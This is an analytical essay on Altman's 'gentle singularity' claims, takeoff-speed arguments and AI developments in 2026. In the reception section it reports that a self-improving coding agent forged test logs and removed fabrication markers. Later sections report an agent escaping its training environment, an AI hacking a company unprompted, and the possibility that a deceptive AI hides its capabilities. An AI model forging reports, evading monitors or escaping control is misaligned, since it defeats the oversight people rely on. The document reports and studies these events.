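# Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" and its analogies for a gradual AI takeoff

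## What the essay claims and how it was received

*The Gentle Singularity* is an essay of just under 2,000 words that Sam Altman published on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. Altman cofounded and runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so he was writing about a technology he sells. He predicts that AI will soon far exceed human abilities, that science and the economy will change enormously as a result, and that people will mostly find these changes manageable as they live through them.

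### The terms

The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI-driven change happens too fast for people to follow or predict. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, take their definition from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993, Vinge described a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, after which progress accelerates beyond human prediction or control. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in a 2005 book, in which he expected human-level AI around 2029 and humans to merge with computers around 2045.

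Kurzweil had in mind an unmistakable break, whereas Altman expects the change to begin while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out the problem that anyone can take each new AI ability as one more sign that the transformation has arrived. A gentle singularity has no obvious starting point, and it is hard to say what would show that it had not begun.

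Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Altman (2025) loosely defines in another blog post, *Three Observations*, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A gradual takeoff, unlike an abrupt one, leaves people and institutions time to respond as it happens. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Each round of improvement could shorten the next, which would speed up takeoff.

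### The argument of the essay

Altman opens by saying that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return, so the image implies that nobody can now stop the process. He then reassures readers that life so far is "much less weird" than he thinks it should be: robots do not walk the streets, people still die of disease, and space is still hard to reach. He also believes that the least likely part of the work is over, because the scientific insights behind OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and o3 will take the field very far. McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, takes this to mean that developers are now executing a known plan rather than betting on unknown breakthroughs. Altman gives no argument for this claim, though much of his confidence depends on it.

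Altman then gives dated forecasts, which become more tentative for later years. He writes that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, had already arrived in 2025 and could do real cognitive work. Systems that can work out novel insights "will likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

Altman writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. In other ways, which he also calls very important, the decade will probably be unlike any earlier time, because intelligence and energy, whose scarcity has long limited human progress, will become abundant. In his passage-by-passage reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the first claim sets a very low bar. People in 1000 BCE also loved their families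 and played games, he argues, so Altman is asserting little more than that people in the 2030s will be alive. This objection seems right. The reassuring half of the forecast would hold in almost any future short of catastrophe, so readers learn little from it about how gentle the change will be.

Altman argues that feedback loops drive the change. He writes that scientists already report being two or three times more productive with AI, and that AI researchers can use the same tools to build better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that it differs from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved. Riemer and Peter object that a model never edits its own weights, the numbers set by training, and that people start every round of training. This does not contradict Altman, who claims only that the tools help. OpenAI has since made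 the stronger version a goal. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company plans for an automated AI researcher and expects that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

The productivity figure is hearsay. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the scientists' wages should also have doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz, with help from an OpenAI model, answered that contracts and bargaining hold wages back for years after a technical change. If so, flat pay would neither refute nor support the claim.

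Other loops run through the physical economy. Investors who expect profits from AI pay for more data centres, which run more powerful AI, which attracts more investment. Altman suggests that if people build the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means, those robots could then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. He expects the cost of intelligence to eventually fall close to the cost of electricity, and he puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. People who fear an abrupt takeoff point to the same kind of loops. Altman does not estimate how fast they would run, though he says twice that the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different".

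The essay uses three comparisons to present this acceleration as gentle. Exponential progress looks vertical to a person facing forward and flat to a person looking back, but it is one smooth curve. People soon treat wonders as routine, moving quickly from marveling that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. And a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs fake, though the people doing them find them important. Each comparison contrasts how a change looks from a distance with how it feels to the people living through it, and Altman trusts the latter view each time. He acknowledges "very hard parts", including the loss of whole classes of jobs, but expects the world to grow rich enough to consider policies that were never affordable before.

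Altman turns to safety only near the end, with a plan in two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which serves a user's short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eli Lifland worried that this example is misleading, because developers may be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal, short-term or long-term. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, with users free to act within broad bounds that society sets.

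Altman closes the essay with a wish: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." He later became less sure that this would happen without intervention. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman asked on a December 2026 podcast for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go.

### Altman's earlier essays on the pace of AI

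Altman had already argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI would help by releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from each. He added that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. But he expected the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly, and thought that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

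In 2023, Altman presented a gradual takeoff as a goal that developers might have to work for, but by June 2025 he was forecasting one. The later essay leaves out the warning about fast final stages, and Altman does not explain why.

The 2023 text also contains an argument for developing AGI soon. A forum discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, quotes a passage in which Altman sorts futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He writes that many at OpenAI think the safest combination is AGI soon with a slow takeoff, partly because of what he calls a compute overhang. If AGI comes late, the world will have accumulated so much computing power by then that the first such system could scale up very quickly. If it comes soon, scarce hardware will slow it down. One commenter replied that Altman's later fundraising for chip manufacturing would increase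 the supply of computing power, which seemed inconsistent with worrying about an overhang, and suspected that the argument was a rationalisation. The objection has force, but it concerns Altman's sincerity more than whether the argument is sound.

*The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), dated 23 September 2024, is closer in tone to the 2025 essay. Altman promises abilities that would have seemed like magic to our grandparents, and describes this as an old phenomenon "newly accelerated". The same idea underlies the smooth curve in the 2025 essay. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, readers focused on his remark that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two to three thousand days from that date is between early 2030 and the end of 2032. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Altman also acknowledged the story would not be entirely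 positive.

*Three Observations*, which Altman posted on 9 February 2025, comes closest to a quantitative case for smoothness. He proposes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Every tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, giving developers "continuous and predictable" gains. He also estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. For comparison, he puts Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, at a doubling every 18 months, which is about 1.6-fold a year.

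His remaining observation is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", which is in tension with a gentle takeoff. If intelligence *I* grows as the logarithm of resources *R*, then any exponential function of *I* is some power of *R*, so a value that grows faster than every exponential in *I* must eventually outgrow every power of *R*. Altman concludes that investors have no reason to stop. But it also follows that steady growth in intelligence could have very uneven effects on society, and people have to live through those effects. In the same post he asserts, without argument, that the world "will not change all at once; it never does".

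OpenAI as a company was also moving toward a gradual view of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes how the company came to regard its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as "outsized caution" that stemmed from imagining AGI as a sudden event. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account, arguing that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the step-by-step approach it now favours. If he is right, believing in gradual progress is no reason to be less careful with each release.

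### The reception

Research on self-improving software gave the essay some support. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, his newsletter for Fortune, pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from the AI researcher Jeff Clune and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In this system, a coding agent takes a benchmark test, examines the logs of its performance, proposes and makes a single change to its own code, and takes the test again. The system archives working versions, even those that score worse than the version they came from, and the agent may modify any of them next so that it does not get stuck on a dead end. After 80 generations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on another test, Polyglot, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, compared with 16% for the best agent coded by hand.

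The improvements still worked when the researchers switched to a different underlying language model. That suggests the system had learned to make better use of a model rather than to make a better model. The result is evidence for Altman's larval stage, but not for any particular speed of takeoff. The system also sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had not run, and forged the logs. When the researchers rewarded it for reducing such fabrications, it often did so, but in some cases it removed the markers they were using to detect them. Kahn concluded that Altman might be right about the event horizon, but that it remained to be seen whether the singularity would be gentle.

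Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the essay. Some called it hype, meaning that the technology will not do what Altman promises. Others thought the technology may well do it, and found the essay complacent because Altman plays down the consequences. These criticisms are in tension, because the further off superintelligence is, the less reason there is to worry about its consequences.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer, accused Altman of hype within hours. He wrote on X that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to keep, and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same, according to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about its technology. Altman replied that he could not tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely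 intellectually dishonest", and cited hundreds of millions of happy users. Marcus answered that he would praise OpenAI's achievements if Altman had not helped to overstate what the technology could do now and in the near future. In 2023 the two had sat side by side at a US Senate hearing and urged politicians to consider regulation, according to AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent skeptic doubles down* (2025).

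The popularity of ChatGPT does not show that superintelligence is close, which was the promise in dispute. The comparison with Theranos goes too far, since anyone could try ChatGPT and judge what it did. The dated forecasts are a better test, because readers can check each one in the year given. The commentator Ethan Mollick called them bold and "very testable" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2025, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*). Pethokoukis himself was sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. For the same reason he doubted the timeline, and he found no sign of it in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. He read the essay as an attempt to persuade a worried public. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, had just warned of mass unemployment,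 and a Pew survey had found only 17% of Americans positive about AI.

Mowshowitz argued that the essay is complacent given its own forecasts. If robots arrive by about 2028 and superintelligence by 2035, he could not see why people would go on doing roughly what they do now with better tools. Altman says people can adapt to almost anything, but Mowshowitz objected that they can't adapt to changes that kill them or take away what they need to survive. He also complained that the plan for alignment amounts to "solve alignment", without saying how or how hard that might be. Finally, he saw a tension between Altman's two steps, because if every AI system acts on what humanity collectively wants, it is unclear how much freedom individual users have left, or who decides what the collective wants.

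Friendlier readers had related worries. McKay thought that gentleness might be the most dangerous feature of the change, because a dramatic break can force a society to adapt, while a slow change that later speeds up can catch it unprepared. Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* welcomes Altman's optimism but faults him for not explaining who will distribute and control the technology. Altman had written that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any one company, though he headed the company whose chatbot dominated the consumer market.

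## The smooth curve and the case for an abrupt takeoff

Altman expects a manageable takeoff mainly because of the shape of the curve. He asks readers to compare how extraordinary something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how ordinary the five years felt. He expects the next stretch to feel much the same.

### What a smooth curve can and cannot tell

Suppose that AI capability, however one measures it, doubles every year. In five years it will be 2⁵ = 32 times its present level, and five years ago it was 1/32 of that level. The curve looks steep ahead and flat behind, as Altman says. But these ratios are the same at every date, because an exponential curve has no bend where the steep part begins. If superintelligence lies at some fixed height on the curve, the curve looks the same one year before reaching it as it does fifty years before. So the calm of 2020 to 2025 is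 weak evidence about the years that follow.

A curve can also be smooth without doubling at a steady rate. Suppose better AI speeds up AI research, so that the percentage growth rate rises in step with capability. The simplest such equation is f' = f², and its solution is f(t) = 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as the date T approaches. Capability doubles every time the remaining time halves. With 24 months left, the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after it 6, then 3, and all the remaining doublings fit within the 24 months. Yet this hyperbolic curve has no jump or corner before T. In retrospect, it even looks flatter than an exponential that doubles every year. Five years ago there were 84 months left, so capability was 24/84 of its present level, or 29%, compared with 3% for the exponential.

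Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would eventually flatten the curve. But the first six doublings, a 64-fold rise, take less than 24 months in total, and the sixth takes only about 11 days. These shortages would have to slow growth early to keep the change manageable.

How gentle a takeoff feels thus depends on how the doubling time compares with the time people need to respond. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, AI that doubles in capability every year will be four times as capable by the time the law passes. AI that doubles every month will be about 17 million times as capable, even though its growth is also a smooth exponential.

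Altman gives no doubling time, but he imagines AI doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which is 10 or 120 times today's pace. If capability had been doubling yearly and sped up as much as research did, it would then double every five weeks or every three days. The legislature's two years would span 20 or 240 years of research at the old pace. This conversion probably overstates the speed, since progress also depends on hardware and experiments. Even so, the faster case is hard to reconcile with Altman's expectation that the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable".

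### The event horizon

The essay's opening image has the same difficulty. In general relativity, a traveller falling into a black hole meets no wall or visible boundary at the event horizon. The danger comes from the difference in gravity between head and feet, which at the horizon is smaller for larger black holes. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about four million times the mass of the Sun. At its horizon the difference is roughly a ten-thousandth of the gravity on Earth's surface, so the traveller would feel nothing unusual when crossing it. But every path from there leads inward, and the traveller would reach the centre within about a minute.

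A crossing can therefore be uneventful even when disaster has become unavoidable. Altman takes comfort in how normal life still seems, but life would also seem normal to someone who had just crossed the event horizon of a large black hole. This is an inference from the physics that Altman does not draw himself. The analogy also cannot show that an AI takeoff is irreversible, because people can shut down data centres but cannot leave a black hole.

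### The case for an abrupt takeoff

Mowshowitz made a similar point without the physics. If takeoff has started, he wrote, the present normality is the "calm before the storm", or perhaps just "how exponentials work". He argued that the world will become strange when someone builds superintelligence, not when they are close to building it. He found no basis for expecting that living through it would be manageable. He also rejected the common retort that the singularity has been mild so far, pointing out that nobody has built superintelligence yet.

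He complains that Altman's plan amounts to "solve alignment", and argues that a singularity can stay gentle only if people find the right answers about alignment and control. If so, a gentle takeoff depends on solving the problem, and Altman cannot also rely on it to provide the time for solving it. Lifland's doubt that developers can align a superintelligence with any goal adds to the difficulty. Jeffrey Ladish replied to Lifland that Altman had chosen a reasonable target, because giving an AI a long-term goal is one case of giving it any goal, but Ladish also thought Altman "wildly optimistic".

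Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who leans towards a gradual takeoff, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt one that probably destroys humanity. Christiano put the disagreement in measurable terms by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year (100%). At the time of the debate, output was growing by almost 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

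Passing this test would not make a takeoff gentle in Altman's sense. The hyperbolic curve passes it, doubling in four years, then in two, then in one. People would have two years between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling.

Christiano argues that anyone who can build a powerful machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, which would already have been useful. People would therefore see the transformation coming. He also notes that even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential on a graph of British output.

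Yudkowsky replies that progress can look smooth in retrospect, on the right metric, and still be abrupt in everything people care about. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Yudkowsky adds that regulation may keep useful AI out of the economy until very late, and that a deceptive AI may hide what it can do. In either case, people would see little warning in economic output.

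He also thinks that the underlying progress may be discontinuous. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make their products useful and would not miss a large, easy improvement. This is a good answer for abilities that companies already know how to measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities nobody has thought to look for.

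Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most sharply about recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagines minds running a million times as fast as ours and asks whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Dividing a year and a half by a million gives less than a minute. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, which fits what Altman calls the larval stage. But self-improvement is also mediocre on the early part of a hyperbolic curve, so Christiano's reply is a stronger argument against a sudden jump than against a short takeoff.

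### Forecasts and real work

Data from inside AI companies have given gradualists new support. Many forecasters rely on the task horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks it on benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside the two companies.

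At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The forecast in AI 2027, an influential fast-takeoff scenario, was too high by factors of 111 and 114. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons on real work were about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap between OpenAI's data and the forecasts also widened from June to October. Naam suspects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier.

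The size of these ratios depends heavily on the requirement of 80% success. According to *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, OpenAI also reported that the share of tasks its agents completed unaided, among those that would take a human researcher two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI's agents thus fail about one time in five on 12-minute tasks, yet succeed almost half the time on tasks at least ten times as long. A doubling in seven months is also hardly evidence of slow progress. The same article reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier trend since October 2025. The researchers thought AI-assisted research was a likely cause but could not rule out others.

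Naam's comparison is good evidence that the best-known fast forecasts were too early. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because a hyperbolic takeoff would also look slow until near the end.

### Perplexity and sudden abilities

The day after Naam's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of progress that the company had kept private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of a modern AI system comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Other techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced. Log-perplexity measures how well the model predicts. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

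L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. Pachocki's figures appear in English in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, adds the ability that appeared at each level. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives the value for a model that OpenAI has not released. The middle column below converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

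| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | a run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.732 | 48% | unreleased OpenAI model |
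| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further transformative abilities expected, of unknown kind |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. 虎嗅网 reports that when log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the staff's chat threads. Pachocki thinks AI research could advance just as suddenly. He warns of "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements as soon as 2027", and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

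A continuous measure can easily hide a sudden change of this kind. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps in a row, with the same chance of success at each step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step it will succeed more than a third of the time, and at 99.99% about nine times in ten. The model goes from almost never completing the proof to usually completing it, while its reliability on single steps rises by less than one percentage point. Pachocki also points out that nobody knows how much of the text is inherently unpredictable. That unpredictability sets a floor on log-perplexity, and close to the floor a tiny fall could mean a large gain in intelligence.

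*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. This matters more for safety than whether the line is smooth, because a developer who cannot predict what the next 0.03 will bring cannot prepare for it. A gradualist can fairly answer that the mathematical abilities had precursors, since models already had near-perfect scores on a hard American school competition in December 2024, well before they produced groundbreaking research.

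Perplexity can mislead in the other direction too. Mowshowitz notes that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Those gains came from reasoning and from training after the pretraining stage. Perplexity then began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped steeply by GPT-6.2. This pattern, on OpenAI's own preferred measure, does not look much like Altman's one smooth curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

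Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they have reached specific safety milestones, with perplexity as one of the measures. A limit on perplexity alone would still let capabilities improve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

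### Altman's position in 2026

On 25 July 2026, Altman told the Relentless podcast that humanity was now in the singularity, which had been a distant dream at best ten years earlier. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, explains that he still meant a quiet transformation rather than a sudden rupture. According to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he described a continuing exponential with no single point of ignition, but also a decisive period in which the curve could go in very different directions. The idea of a decisive period is hard to find in the 2025 essay. He named AI authoritarianism, in which a small group controls the technology, as the greatest current risk, and said that people who trade freedom for safety always lose in the long run. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology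 had hacked another company on its own.

Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September Altman was saying safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. That month the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was training it.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked all leading developers to accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but they would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would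 rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because they do tie the first threshold to a testable criterion, whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was in some respects harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so the first threshold may be close if the company takes its own criterion seriously.

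On the same day, Amodei proposed a more concrete way to slow progress. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A compulsory wait addresses the hyperbolic case directly, because it stops the rounds of improvement from getting ever shorter. But if each round doubled capability and took only the two weeks of waiting, capability would still double 26 times in a year, a 67-million-fold increase.

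In an interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had said it was inside the singularity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman called himself a natural accelerationist who had regretfully come to support a cap. He was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, but he still hoped for something closer to the Renaissance than to the Industrial Revolution.

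In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman also said that time had begun to feel strange. He claimed that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly well and people in 2020 could roughly predict 2025, but that he could not now say with confidence what would happen in 2029. He is surely too generous to the forecasters of 2000. Still, his impression fits badly with the smooth-curve argument, because on a steady exponential people can see equally far ahead at every date. One would expect foresight to shrink like this, from twenty years to five and then to less than three, if the doublings were getting shorter.

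Altman therefore no longer treats a manageable takeoff as the likely result of the curve itself, and now thinks developers must agree to make it manageable. This also weakens his event horizon analogy, because nobody can control the speed of an object that has already fallen in. He still believes OpenAI should keep building. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The appeal to society to set the bounds predates the 2025 essay. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, the company's leaders wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that "we don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". Three years later, Altman and Brockman still leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without describing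 how society would decide.

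## Why new AI abilities soon seem ordinary

Altman writes that after some initial shock, "most of us are pretty used to" living with AI. More generally, he writes, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". In business, table stakes are the minimum anyone needs to compete, so he is claiming both that people stop being impressed by AI and that they soon cannot do without it.

### How a wonder becomes routine

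A new ability surprises people at first. As they grow familiar with it, their expectations rise, and they judge the next ability by the new standard. Altman's example of the paragraph and the novel follows this pattern, and he gives two more. People go from being amazed that AI can make life-saving diagnoses to wondering when it can develop cures, and from being amazed that it can write a small computer program to wondering when it can create a whole company.

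A novel is mostly a longer piece of writing than a paragraph, but a cure needs laboratory work and trials on patients, and a company needs customers. People can therefore expect things far beyond anything AI has done. The examples are good evidence that people become impatient but weaker evidence that they are comfortable, since someone who wonders when AI will create an entire company may be dreading it.

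Computer scientists have long noticed a related pattern, the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess was a standard test of machine intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, after which many people decided chess was only calculation. The AI effect is a change in what people mean by intelligence rather than the change in feeling that Altman describes.

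In psychology, habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. People who live beside a railway, for example, stop noticing the trains. The response tends to return when the stimulus changes. Habituation therefore supports Altman's claim about a chatbot that people use every day, but gives less support to his forecast, in which people keep meeting new abilities.

Habituation also takes time. Altman expects that "expectations will go up, but capabilities will go up equally quickly", but expectations can lag behind AI just as laws can. If people always expect AI to be as capable as it was a year ago, and its capability doubles every month, the latest system will be 4,096 times as capable as they expect. So habituation can keep a takeoff feeling gentle only if people's expectations keep up with AI.

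### Two other explanations for the calm

Mowshowitz thinks people mostly ignore AI rather than get used to it. He was not used to OpenAI's o3-pro model himself, and had not found time to work out everything it could do. In his view, busy people find a few easy uses, take those for granted and do not notice how much they are missing. He thinks this is also why 2025 had so few AI-driven scams, deepfakes and cybercrimes, and no giant boost in productivity.

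Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. A hospital, for instance, may have to change its procedures, contracts and training before a better model makes much difference to patients. On this view, daily life feels calm because AI has not yet changed much of it.

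If people are calm about AI because they have got used to it, those who use it most should be the least surprised by it. If Mowshowitz is right, people should become more surprised as they explore what AI can do, and its effects could grow suddenly without any new model once enough people, including criminals, learn to use the existing ones. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, upheaval should come first in fields where organisations have little to change. Other fields could still face upheaval later, even if everyone in them already finds AI boring.

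Altman has since supplied some evidence for these rival views. In an August 2026 interview, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said he had expected GPT-4 to reshape the software industry quickly in 2023 and had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists much as he has for twenty years, although he has OpenAI's own agent, Codex. Altman may be right that wonders soon become routine, but if he can manage without Codex himself, he was too quick to assume that they also become indispensable.

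### The discoveries of 2026

The essay correctly predicted that systems able to work out novel insights would arrive in 2026. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Altman told Fortune that he had not expected this so soon. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

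The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the difference between the actual number of primes up to n and the number expected from this model grows only slightly faster than √n.

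Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

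Many mathematicians did not find this routine. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) writes that Alpöge's understated announcement sent shivers down his spine. He compares it to waking up to find that a mountain he had always seen from his bedroom window has vanished, and that other landmarks may be next. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to pay. In *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) reports that the institute's president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

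Others were angry. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accuses AI companies of valuing technical validity over understanding, and says mathematicians saw "their world inverted" within months. Mathematicians made much the same complaint in 1976 about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, so they did not invent this standard in response to AI. Their complaint therefore doesn't seem to be a case of the AI effect, in which they would have decided that proof was never the point once a machine could supply it.

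There were also signs that people were getting used to AI's abilities, some very quickly. Aaronson's nine-year-old son said he was "not even surprised at this point", and Aaronson wondered whether only people who grew up when humans did the mathematics could be surprised. Eighteen minutes after he published his post, a reader commented that the result was cool but would not pay the bills, and asked for treatments for diseases, a workable fusion reactor and an engine for interstellar travel. This is almost exactly the step from diagnosis to cure that Altman describes.

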